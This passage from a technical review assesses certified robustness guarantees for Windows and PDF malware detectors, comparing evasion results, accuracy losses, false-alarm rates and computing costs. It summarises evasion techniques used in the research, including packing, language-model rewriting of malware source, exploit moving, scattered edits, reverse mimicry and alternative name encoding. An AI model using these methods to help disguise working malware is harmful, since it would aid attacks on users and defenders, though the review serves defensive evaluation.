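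Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used five automatic tools to make about 78,000 altered Windows malware programs. They report that 98.35 per cent of the programs labelled by family and 92.20 per cent of those labelled by type evaded the tree ensemble trained on EMBER. These rates may overstate what the edits achieved, because the dataset includes programs that the ensemble had missed before any edit. It originally caught only 42.1 per cent of the family-labelled files.

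The tools' edits vary widely in size. Changing a checksum, a timestamp or one letter of a section name takes at most a few bytes, and one of the tools removes unnecessary changes after evading the detector. RS-Del could certify many files against these small edits. Chunk voting suits edits that add sections or append data, if the additions are short enough relative to the file. But the tools often combine several changes, and a certificate is useful only if it covers all of them together.

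Neither method can usefully certify robustness against packing, which compresses a program and decompresses it at run time. Packing replaces most of the file's bytes, so the edit distance is close to the length of the file and nearly every chunk changes. According to Košťál and Jureček, packing was the most consistently effective change in tests of Gym-malware, an early tool for generating altered malware.

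Rewriting the source code and compiling it again also puts a program beyond these bounds. *LLMalMorph* (2025) describes a system in which a language model rewrites parts of a program's source code. The system produced 618 variants of 10 malware samples, and detection rates fell for more than 72 per cent of the variants. For four of the samples, at least 66 per cent of the evasive variants still worked as before. Some products may still detect a variant whose detection rate fell, and the method works only for attackers who have the source code.

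Some tools rewrite the compiled program directly. Giri and colleagues compared file hashes before and after rewriting to confirm that their tool had changed the files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one byte of the file changes, so the test can't distinguish a one-byte edit from a rewrite of the whole program. Without the edit distance or the number of altered chunks, we can't tell how many of these files a byte-level certificate would have covered.

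## How do verified PDF classifiers fare against attackers who exceed the bounds?

Attackers can easily exceed the bounds of a verified PDF classifier. Chen and colleagues trained the network Robust A+B to withstand any deletion within one subtree (property A) and any insertion within one subtree (property B). Its certificates don't cover an attacker who adds one object to each of two subtrees. Chen and colleagues argue that such small guarantees are still useful because they make larger attacks harder.

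### Why a small guarantee might slow a large attack

Many automated attacks are searches that start from a malicious PDF, make changes, discard variants that no longer work and continue from those the classifier rates most benign. A correctly formed PDF is a tree, so every change amounts to inserting or deleting parts of it. If a single insertion or deletion evades the classifier, the search can end almost at once. Otherwise the attacker needs a combination of changes, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with their length.

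The certificates prove only the first step of this argument. An attacker might still evade the classifier with just two changes, or one replacement. A small edit can also lower the score without changing the verdict, and the attacker can use that drop to choose the next edit. Only experiments can show how much longer the search becomes.

### A search that keeps the malware working

The most direct test used 500 malicious PDFs that produce network activity when opened. An evolutionary attack randomly deleted, inserted and replaced objects, using material from four PDFs that the classifier scored as especially benign. The attack used the classifier's scores but had no access to its weights, and a sandbox checked that each variant was still malicious. Chen and colleagues first had to strengthen an existing attack, which failed even against the ordinary network because many of its edits did not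 change the classifier's features.

| Classifier | Changes needed to evade it on every file |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 |
| Adversarially retrained A+B | 6 |
| Ensemble A+B | 7 |
| Robust A+B | 43 |

A single change was enough to evade the ordinary network on 99.6 per cent of the files. Evading Robust A+B took a median of 11 changes, and 15 were enough for 63 per cent of the files. Evading it on every file took up to 475 changed features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network.

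These results support the claim that robust training lengthens the search, but certificates for properties A and B can't fully explain them. Ensemble A+B also has high reported certified accuracy on both, yet evading it took only one more change than evading the retrained network, which has no certificates for insertions. Chen and colleagues point to property C, deletion within two subtrees, where Robust A+B has a much higher certified accuracy than the ensemble.

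According to the paper's summary, attackers need up to 10 times as many feature changes and 21 times as many file edits. The 21-fold increase matches the comparison with the ordinary network, where the number of edits rises from 2 to 43, but the number of changed features rises only 3.6 times in that comparison. The tenfold increase comes from a comparison with a monotonic classifier, under different attacks.

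An earlier version of the paper measured time instead, using a previous Robust A+B model. In ten hours, the evolutionary attack evaded the ordinary network on 185 files and the robust one on 4. The researchers then made one change to adapt the attack to the defence, spreading its edits over different subtrees. Evasions of the robust network rose to 46, so it slowed the attack only fourfold rather than 46-fold. Each evasion took about 13 minutes on a desktop computer, which is a small obstacle for an attacker who needs only one file to get through.

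Much of the original slowdown therefore depended on the attacker's ignorance. The robust network's scores often led the first attack in the wrong direction, while the informed attack made steady progress. The informed attack's successful evasions still required an average of 17 insertions and deletions across 11 subtrees. Against the ordinary network, 80 per cent of successful evasions needed only one or two edits.

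### Moving the exploit and scattering the edits

For the published version, Chen and colleagues designed a separate adaptive attack for each of three classifiers, exploiting the edits that the classifier's robustness properties don't cover. Robust A+B+E is also trained against insertions anywhere in the file (property E).

| Classifier | Adaptive attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic, 100 trees | Moves the exploit elsewhere in the file | Accuracy falls to 29.7% after one move and to zero within 10 changed features |
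| Robust A+B | Scatters insertions and deletions over many subtrees | Median evasion takes 8 edits and changes 289 features |
| Robust A+B+E | Combines both | Accuracy is still 44% after three weeks |

Moving an exploit removes one path and adds another, and monotonicity does not protect against the removal. This weakness matters especially for PDFs. The monotonic detector in *More Is Never Less* was never evaded in tests on Android apps, but the paper excludes removal from its threat model and notes that PDF attackers also delete content.

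Robust A+B+E has no certificate against a move either, because its properties cover deletions and insertions separately. Its better result comes from testing it against an attack, so 44 per cent is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that the attack's search got stuck and would need improvement to evade the classifier fully.

The scattered attack on Robust A+B shows how hard it is to define an attacker's effort. Compared with the attack that ignored the defence, the median number of edits fell from 11 to 8, but the median number of changed features rose from 228 to 289. Even the scattered attack's smallest evasion changed 263 features, more than the other attack's median. Feature counts like these depend on the route the search happened to take, so they can't establish the smallest change that would evade the classifier.

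### Starting from a benign PDF

In reverse mimicry, the attacker puts malicious content into a benign PDF without consulting the classifier, so a defence that only lengthens the attacker's search doesn't help. Robust A+B detected none of the resulting files, Robust A+B+E detected 50.8 per cent, and the monotonic classifier with 100 trees detected 48.8 per cent.

Property E probably explains much of the difference between the two robust networks. A benign PDF already has content in many subtrees, so the finished file resembles a malicious PDF with insertions everywhere. If it contains all the paths of some malicious PDF that has a certificate for E, the classifier must flag it, whatever other paths it contains. The files that evaded Robust A+B+E must therefore lack at least one path from every such PDF. This can easily happen because the attacker needs to transplant only the exploit, not the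 rest of the malicious document.

Chen and colleagues propose training classifiers to satisfy properties for benign PDFs, as a defence against attacks that start from them. The usual kind of certificate would make this problem worse, because a classifier certified against all insertions into a benign PDF would have to keep calling it benign after someone inserted an exploit.

### Evading vectors and working malware

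Chen and colleagues also ran their gradient attack, which changes features rather than files, with no limit on the number of changes. Robust A+B kept an accuracy of 7.38 per cent after 200,000 steps, the best result of any neural network tested. The attack made no progress after step 60, however, so the number of steps makes this result look more impressive than it is. The accuracy of Robust A+B+E, despite its additional property, fell to zero within 68 changed features.

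To find out how many of these evasions were real, Chen and colleagues converted the evading vectors for 495 files back into PDFs. They extracted the features again and ran the PDFs in a sandbox. In the last column below, an evasion counts only if the PDF was still malicious.

| Classifier | Accuracy on evading vectors | Accuracy on rebuilt PDFs | Accuracy when only working malware counts as an evasion |
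|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 28.48% | 98.78% |
| Robust C | 0% | 5.86% | 74.55% |
| Robust A+B | 7.38% | 99.80% | 100% |
| Robust A+B+E | 0% | 40.61% | 87.88% |
| Average of 13 neural networks | 0.62% | 35.23% | 94.25% |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy rises in the second column because the rebuilt PDFs don't always have the intended features. It rises again in the third because many of the PDFs are no longer malicious. For the ordinary network, 354 of the 495 rebuilt PDFs evaded detection, but only 6 of those 354 were still malicious.

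The high figures in the last column are poor evidence of security, because they mainly show how often one particular attack breaks the malware it is meant to hide. The ordinary network scores higher there than Robust A+B+E, yet the evolutionary attack evaded the ordinary network on every file with at most two changes.

Training against deletions may have made the gradient attack produce more working malware. If deleting the exploit no longer lowers the score much, the attack has to rely on insertions, which leave the exploit intact. This would fit the result for Robust C, which was trained only against deletions and let through 126 working files, the most of any network. It doesn't explain every result, since Robust E, trained only against insertions, let through 58.

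The attack on the monotonic trees used an integer program to find the nearest feature vector that evades them. This always deleted the exploit, so none of the resulting PDFs was malicious. The attack that moves the exploit keeps the malware working, and it defeated the monotonic classifier with 100 trees, a weakness that testing with the integer program alone would have missed.

### An independent test in 2025

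Liu and colleagues tested the released Robust A+B+E model without retraining it. A gradient attack on its features again reduced its accuracy to zero. In a reverse mimicry test with 500 seed files, checked in a sandbox, it detected slightly more than half, consistent with the original result. A genetic attack limited to 1,000 queries left its accuracy at 81 per cent. This is much higher than the 44 per cent after three weeks of adaptive attack, but the genetic attack changed features directly and had far less time.

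For comparison, an uncertified classifier built around seven features closely tied to malicious behaviour and retrained on evasive examples was 94 per cent accurate under the same gradient attack and 71 per cent under the same genetic one. Which of the two classifiers is more accurate therefore depends on the attack. The gradient result may overstate the uncertified model's robustness, because the model is a support vector machine whose score can be almost flat in places, giving a gradient attack little to follow.

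Liu and colleagues' graph-based detector kept at least 98 per cent accuracy under both kinds of attack and caught every reverse mimicry file. The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable with those for the other detectors, because the attacks altered a graph instead of a list of paths. The mimicry test is a fairer comparison because it used actual PDFs. It shows that a detector without certificates can do better than a certified one outside the certified bounds, at least against an attack that wasn't designed for the uncertified detector.

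They also describe a way to evade path features without actually deleting anything. PDF names can be written in an alternative encoding, which may prevent the feature extractor from recognising the paths. The classifier's input then looks as if content had been deleted, although the PDF reader still finds it. Property A may cover the change if it affects one subtree, but a change across many subtrees has the effect of a large deletion without the usual risk of breaking the malware.

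Certificates also don't cover malformed files that the extractor can't read, because those files have no feature list. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Poppler, the software that Hidost uses to read PDFs, failed 632 times.

### Old malware and a coarse measure of distance

All of Chen and colleagues' tests used malware from Contagio, a collection released in 2013. In *PDF Malware Detection based on Stacking Learning*, Issakhani, Victor and colleagues (2022) extracted 28 features from each of its files and found that 44 per cent of the records were duplicates. Removing these left only 3,223 of about 11,200 malicious files. Files with the same 28 features can still differ in their paths, but 500 seeds from such a collection are probably much less varied than 500 unrelated files would be.

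More than 74 per cent of the malicious files contained JavaScript and an action that runs when the file is opened, compared with 0.07 per cent of the benign ones. This could help explain why moving the exploit once was so effective against the monotonic classifier. If most of the training malware launches its script from the same place, a classifier can learn to rely on that place.

The sandbox ran Windows XP and Adobe Reader 8.1.1, so the tests cover only malware that works on obsolete software. Alani and Damiani (2026), in *RIT-PDFMal-2026*, describe more recent malicious PDFs that collect private information through forms or send readers to harmful websites through fake CAPTCHA checks. Mengascini, Graziano and colleagues identified 44 clusters of "clickbait" PDFs, which contain no malware but lure victims to malicious web pages. The exploit-moving attack has no direct equivalent for such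 files, and a search would have to preserve the lure instead of an exploit. The measured increases in attack difficulty may therefore not apply to them.

Subtree distance also makes it hard to measure how far an attacker has exceeded the bounds. Adding one object to each of two small subtrees counts as a larger distance than filling the whole page subtree, although it may be easier. Robust A+B's certificates therefore cover some very large changes but not some very small ones, and an automated attack can move between subtrees with little extra effort.

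## What do the guarantees cost in accuracy, false alarms and computing time?

Certified detectors usually do worse than ordinary ones on files that nobody has attacked. A detector that votes over fragments bases each vote on only part of the file, and one trained to withstand insertions cannot use some signs that a file is benign. In the table, each arrow points from the ordinary detector's figure to the certified detector's.

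| Detector | Test files | Edits covered | Clean accuracy | False-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del, 99.5% deleted | Sleipnir2 | 137 bytes (median) | 98.9% → 96.5% | held at 0.5% | under 17 s to certify a file |
| RS-Del, 99.9% deleted | Sleipnir2 | 688 bytes (median) | 98.9% → 83.7% | held at 0.5% | under 17 s to certify a file |
| RS-Del, 99% deleted | VTFeed | 68 bytes (median) | 98.9% → 86.9% | held at 0.5% | under 65 s to certify a file |
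| DRSM, 8 windows | Files from 2022 | One block of up to 256 KiB | 98.6% → 97.8% | – | – |
| DRSM, 24 windows | Files from 2022 | One block of up to 85 KiB | 98.6% → 90.2% | – | – |
| Chunk voting, 512-byte chunks | BODMAS, up to 1 MB | One block of less than half the file | 97.0% → 96.1% | about 5% (estimate) | 0.05 s per file |
| PDF network Robust A+B | Contagio | Insertions or deletions in one subtree | 99.95% → 99.74% | 0.07% → 0.56% | 84 min to train |
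| PDF network Robust A+B+E | Contagio | The same, plus any insertion | 99.95% → 99.15% | 0.07% → 1.89% | 84 min to train |
| Monotonic PDF classifier, 100 trees | Contagio | Any insertion | 99.95% → 99.04% | 0.07% → 1.78% | 1 min to train |
| Monotonic trees of Incer and colleagues | VirusTotal programs | Any rise in the features | detection rate: about 75% → 62% | 1% | – |
| Non-negative MalConv | Files from 2022 | Appended content, in the original design | 98.6% → 88.4% | – | – |

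Accuracy alone is a poor basis for comparing these rows because a detector can lose accuracy by missing malware or by flagging benign files, and the threshold determines how much of each occurs.

### Deletion smoothing misses more malware

Huang and colleagues hold the false-positive rate at 0.5 per cent, so nearly all of RS-Del's lost accuracy is missed malware. On Sleipnir2, ordinary MalConv misses 1.8 per cent of the malware, and RS-Del at a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent misses 6.8 per cent. Accuracy falls by only 2.4 points because half the test files are benign. At a deletion rate of 99.9 per cent, the published accuracy implies that RS-Del misses between a quarter and a third of the malware.

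RS-Del loses much more accuracy on VTFeed. With 99 per cent of the bytes deleted, it misses about a quarter of the malware, compared with about 2 per cent for ordinary MalConv, and Huang and colleagues' results show a 12-point loss of accuracy. They write that RS-Del loses at most 7 points on this dataset, which is true at a deletion rate of 97 per cent, where accuracy is 92.1 per cent, but not at 99 per cent.

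Ordinary MalConv is equally accurate on Sleipnir2 and VTFeed, so VTFeed is harder only after deletion. The number of bytes left after deletion can't explain this, because at the same deletion rate the base classifier receives about twice as many bytes from a typical VTFeed file. The paper gives certified radii both in bytes and as shares of file length, and these figures imply a typical length of about 260,000 bytes on Sleipnir2 and 560,000 on VTFeed.

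The origin of the files is a more likely explanation. Sleipnir2's benign programs and malware came from separate sources, so they may differ in ways unrelated to harm, such as how much compressed data they contain. Such differences affect byte frequencies, which deletion preserves. VTFeed's benign and malicious files came from the same stream of submissions, so a classifier probably has to rely more on patterns of neighbouring bytes, which deletion destroys. Training a classifier on byte frequencies alone, once on each dataset, would test this explanation.

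Small differences in accuracy between settings mean little. On Sleipnir2, accuracy rose from 97.1 per cent at a deletion rate of 90 per cent to 98.1 per cent at a rate of 99 per cent, although the classifier at the higher rate received only a tenth as many bytes.

### Chunk voting depends on the number of votes

In tests by Saha and colleagues, DRSM's clean accuracy falls from 98.2 per cent with 4 windows to 97.8 with 8, 95.9 with 12, 93.3 with 16, 91.2 with 20 and 90.2 with 24. They explain that a smaller window is less likely to contain enough malicious content for a reliable verdict. With 24 windows, accuracy on the training files is also 90.2 per cent, so the detector isn't simply memorising its training data.

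Window size can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because Gibert and colleagues use much smaller chunks and lose less. A 250,000-byte program gets 489 votes with 512-byte chunks but only three in DRSM with 24 windows, where two wrong votes make the verdict wrong. With hundreds of votes, the verdict can be right despite many wrong votes. Differences between the datasets may also account for part of the gap.

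The next table gives clean accuracy on Gibert and colleagues' test set. AvastConv is a network with four convolutional layers that averages its responses over the whole input.

| Network | Ordinary | 512-byte chunks | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 96.96% | 96.06% | 92.90% | 95.64% | 96.23% |
| MalConvGCT | 96.71% | 95.75% | 96.46% | 96.29% | 93.26% |
| AvastConv | 98.69% | 96.24% | 96.05% | 95.85% | 95.10% |

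Chunk size has no consistent effect. MalConv's figure at 1,024 bytes is much lower than those on either side of it, probably because of chance in training. The test period seems to matter more. AvastConv with chunk voting was about 87 per cent accurate on the validation files and about 96 per cent on the newer test files, while the ordinary version stayed above 98 per cent on both.

False alarms probably also rise, which these accuracies do not show. Chunk voting with MalConv and 512-byte chunks was 96.1 per cent accurate on the full test set and caught 96.8 per cent of the 500 malicious files chosen for the attack tests. If those 500 files are typical and about half the test set is malicious, the detector flagged roughly 5 per cent of the benign files. The same calculation gives less than 1 per cent for ordinary MalConv. With only 500 files, both estimates could be off by about two percentage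 points, but the gap between them is larger than that. Raising the vote threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also lower detection and weaken the certificates for malware.

### False alarms in a million PDFs

For PDFs, almost the only drawback of the guarantees is more false alarms. Judging by the accuracies Chen and colleagues report, the ordinary network, Robust A+B and Robust A+B+E each missed only about one of the 3,448 malicious test files. The table converts the networks' false-positive rates into false alarms per million benign files.

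| Classifier | Flagged, of 2,698 benign files | False-positive rate | False alarms per million | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 | 0.07% | 700 | 90 to 2,700 |
| Robust A+B | 15 | 0.56% | 5,600 | 3,100 to 9,200 |
| Robust A+B+E | 51 | 1.89% | 18,900 | 14,000 to 25,000 |

The ordinary network's rate depends on just two files, so the size of the eightfold increase for Robust A+B is uncertain. There is little doubt that Robust A+B's rate is higher, because the two confidence ranges don't overlap.

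Suppose a mail server receives a million benign PDFs and 1,000 malicious ones, and each classifier catches nearly all the malware. About 59 per cent of the ordinary network's alarms would be real, compared with 15 per cent for Robust A+B and 5 per cent for Robust A+B+E, which would flag about 19 harmless files for each malicious one.

Chen and colleagues kept the edits covered by their guarantees small to avoid a higher false-positive rate. They cite an earlier project in which retraining a classifier on evasive variants of the Contagio malware raised its false-positive rate to as much as 85 per cent. In a similar attempt with Android malware, the rate reached 67 per cent.

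Spam detectors with comparable protection also make more errors. Cost-aware training at least tripled the false-positive rate in most of the reported cases, and enforcing all five global properties lowered the detection rate by 5.4 points.

### Monotonic detectors and the dataset

Monotonicity lowers accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. On Contagio, Chen and colleagues' monotonic classifier with 100 trees is 99.04 per cent accurate. On more than a million VirusTotal programs, Incer and colleagues' monotonic detector caught 62 per cent of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent when tested on files newer than its training files. An unrestricted detector caught about 13 percentage points more, but still missed about a quarter of the malware.

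In results from Gimenez and colleagues, most of the loss in AUC from combining robust features with a monotonic constraint comes from the constraint. Ordinary boosted trees have an AUC of 97.5 per cent on EMBER features and 92.3 per cent on the 40 hand-chosen robust features. Adding the constraint lowers the second figure to 76.2 per cent. On EMBER features, where the constraint provides no guarantee, it lowers AUC by only about 5 points.

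It is less clear how much accuracy non-negative MalConv loses. Saha and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.36 per cent and say that this agrees with the results of Fleshman and colleagues, who proposed the network. However, Saha and colleagues tested their own retrained version, which appears to constrain only the last layer and so may lose accuracy without gaining the guarantee. Its accuracy on the training files was nearly the same, 88.56 per cent, which suggests that the constraint prevents the network from fitting even its training data.

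Gibert and colleagues, by contrast, say the original network's loss of accuracy was slight, although they could not reproduce its results and found no public code or trained weights. Fleshman and colleagues themselves expected some loss. The 88.36 per cent figure is therefore evidence about one reimplementation, and it is still uncertain how much accuracy a correctly constrained version would lose.

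### Predicting and certifying take different amounts of time

RS-Del needs 1,000 shortened copies of a file for a verdict and 4,000 more for a certificate. At a deletion rate of 97 per cent, certifying the 27,832 VTFeed test files took about 500 hours, or 65 seconds per file. Ordinary MalConv classified the same files in four minutes. On Sleipnir2, certifying 13,904 files took 65 hours at a deletion rate of 95 per cent. Certifying them by deleting whole instructions instead of bytes took 140 hours, and certifying them by masking bytes took 210.

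Much of this time is due to unoptimised code. For a 1 MB file at a deletion rate of 99 per cent, Huang and colleagues' program took 8.8 seconds to make 1,000 copies and only 0.04 seconds to classify them. It made the copies in a single process on the main processor and classified them on a graphics card. If making copies took no time, a certified verdict, which requires 5,000 copies, would take about 0.2 seconds.

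A company could also certify only a sample of files to monitor the detector and compute just the verdicts for the rest, because a certificate measures how stable a verdict is but doesn't make it more stable. At the speeds measured on VTFeed, certifying a million files a day would take about 750 machines, while computing only their verdicts would take about 150.

Chunk voting needs no separate certification step, because the vote that gives the verdict also determines the certificate. Gibert and colleagues measured these times per file on an ordinary processor, in seconds:

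| Network | Ordinary | Chunk voting | Deletion, 20 copies | Deletion, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.013 | 0.054 | 0.27 | 1.42 |
| MalConvGCT | 0.058 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 7.31 |
| AvastConv | 0.054 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 5.41 |

Chunk voting takes four times as long as the ordinary network with MalConv, and 10 to 12 times as long with the other two networks. With MalConv, a single machine could still process a million such files in about 15 hours. The deletion figures are for a deletion rate of only 3 per cent. At the higher rates that give useful certificates, the copies would be much shorter and faster to classify.

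Making the PDF networks robust adds training time. The ordinary network trains in less than a minute on a desktop computer, while Robust A+B takes 84 minutes. Training time depends more on the number of boxes than on the strength of the guarantee. Robust B trains on 288,414 boxes in 102 minutes, while Robust E, which covers far more insertions, trains on 6,867 boxes in 6 minutes. The networks are all the same size, so the robust ones classify a PDF as quickly as the ordinary one.

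### What the test sets leave out

Most of these tests use about as many malicious files as benign ones. On a typical computer nearly all files are benign, so accuracy on a balanced test understates the problem of false alarms. Even RS-Del's false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, which is close to that of Robust A+B, means 5,000 false alarms per million benign files. Huang and colleagues say that developers typically aim to keep the rate below a limit of 0.1 to 1 per cent. At the strict end of that range, RS-Del would miss more malware than in its published results.

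The selection of files also makes the task easier. VTFeed leaves out every program flagged by 1 to 39 of the 68 antivirus products, which removes the doubtful cases. Gibert and colleagues excluded programs larger than 1 MB, which removed about a third of BODMAS's malware and half of its benign programs. Huang and colleagues kept larger programs but truncated them at 2 MB.

Huang and colleagues also divided their files at random, so the training and test sets come from the same period and may contain close variants of the same malware. Results from such tests can be misleading. Saha and colleagues tested a MalConv model trained on older collections. It was 98.91 per cent accurate on VTFeed's test files but flagged 12.22 per cent of the benign programs they had collected in 2022, or about 122,000 false alarms per million benign programs. That is many more than any guarantee added in the PDF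 tests. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in benign software over time, but the new programs also came mostly from free download sites, so the change of source may be partly responsible.

Gimenez and colleagues' 2025 test is stricter in one respect, because its 55,000 malicious test files belong to 550 malware families absent from training. But it has only 4,611 benign test files, too few to measure a very low false-positive rate precisely. EMBER2024's collection of initially undetected malware is a harder test of detection.

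Copyright makes it hard to improve tests of byte-level detectors. RS-Del and chunk voting need the original bytes, but researchers often can't redistribute benign commercial programs. EMBER and BODMAS provide only extracted features for their benign files, according to Saha and colleagues, who therefore published download links and file hashes for about 15,500 benign programs. Other researchers can rebuild the collection as long as the links work.
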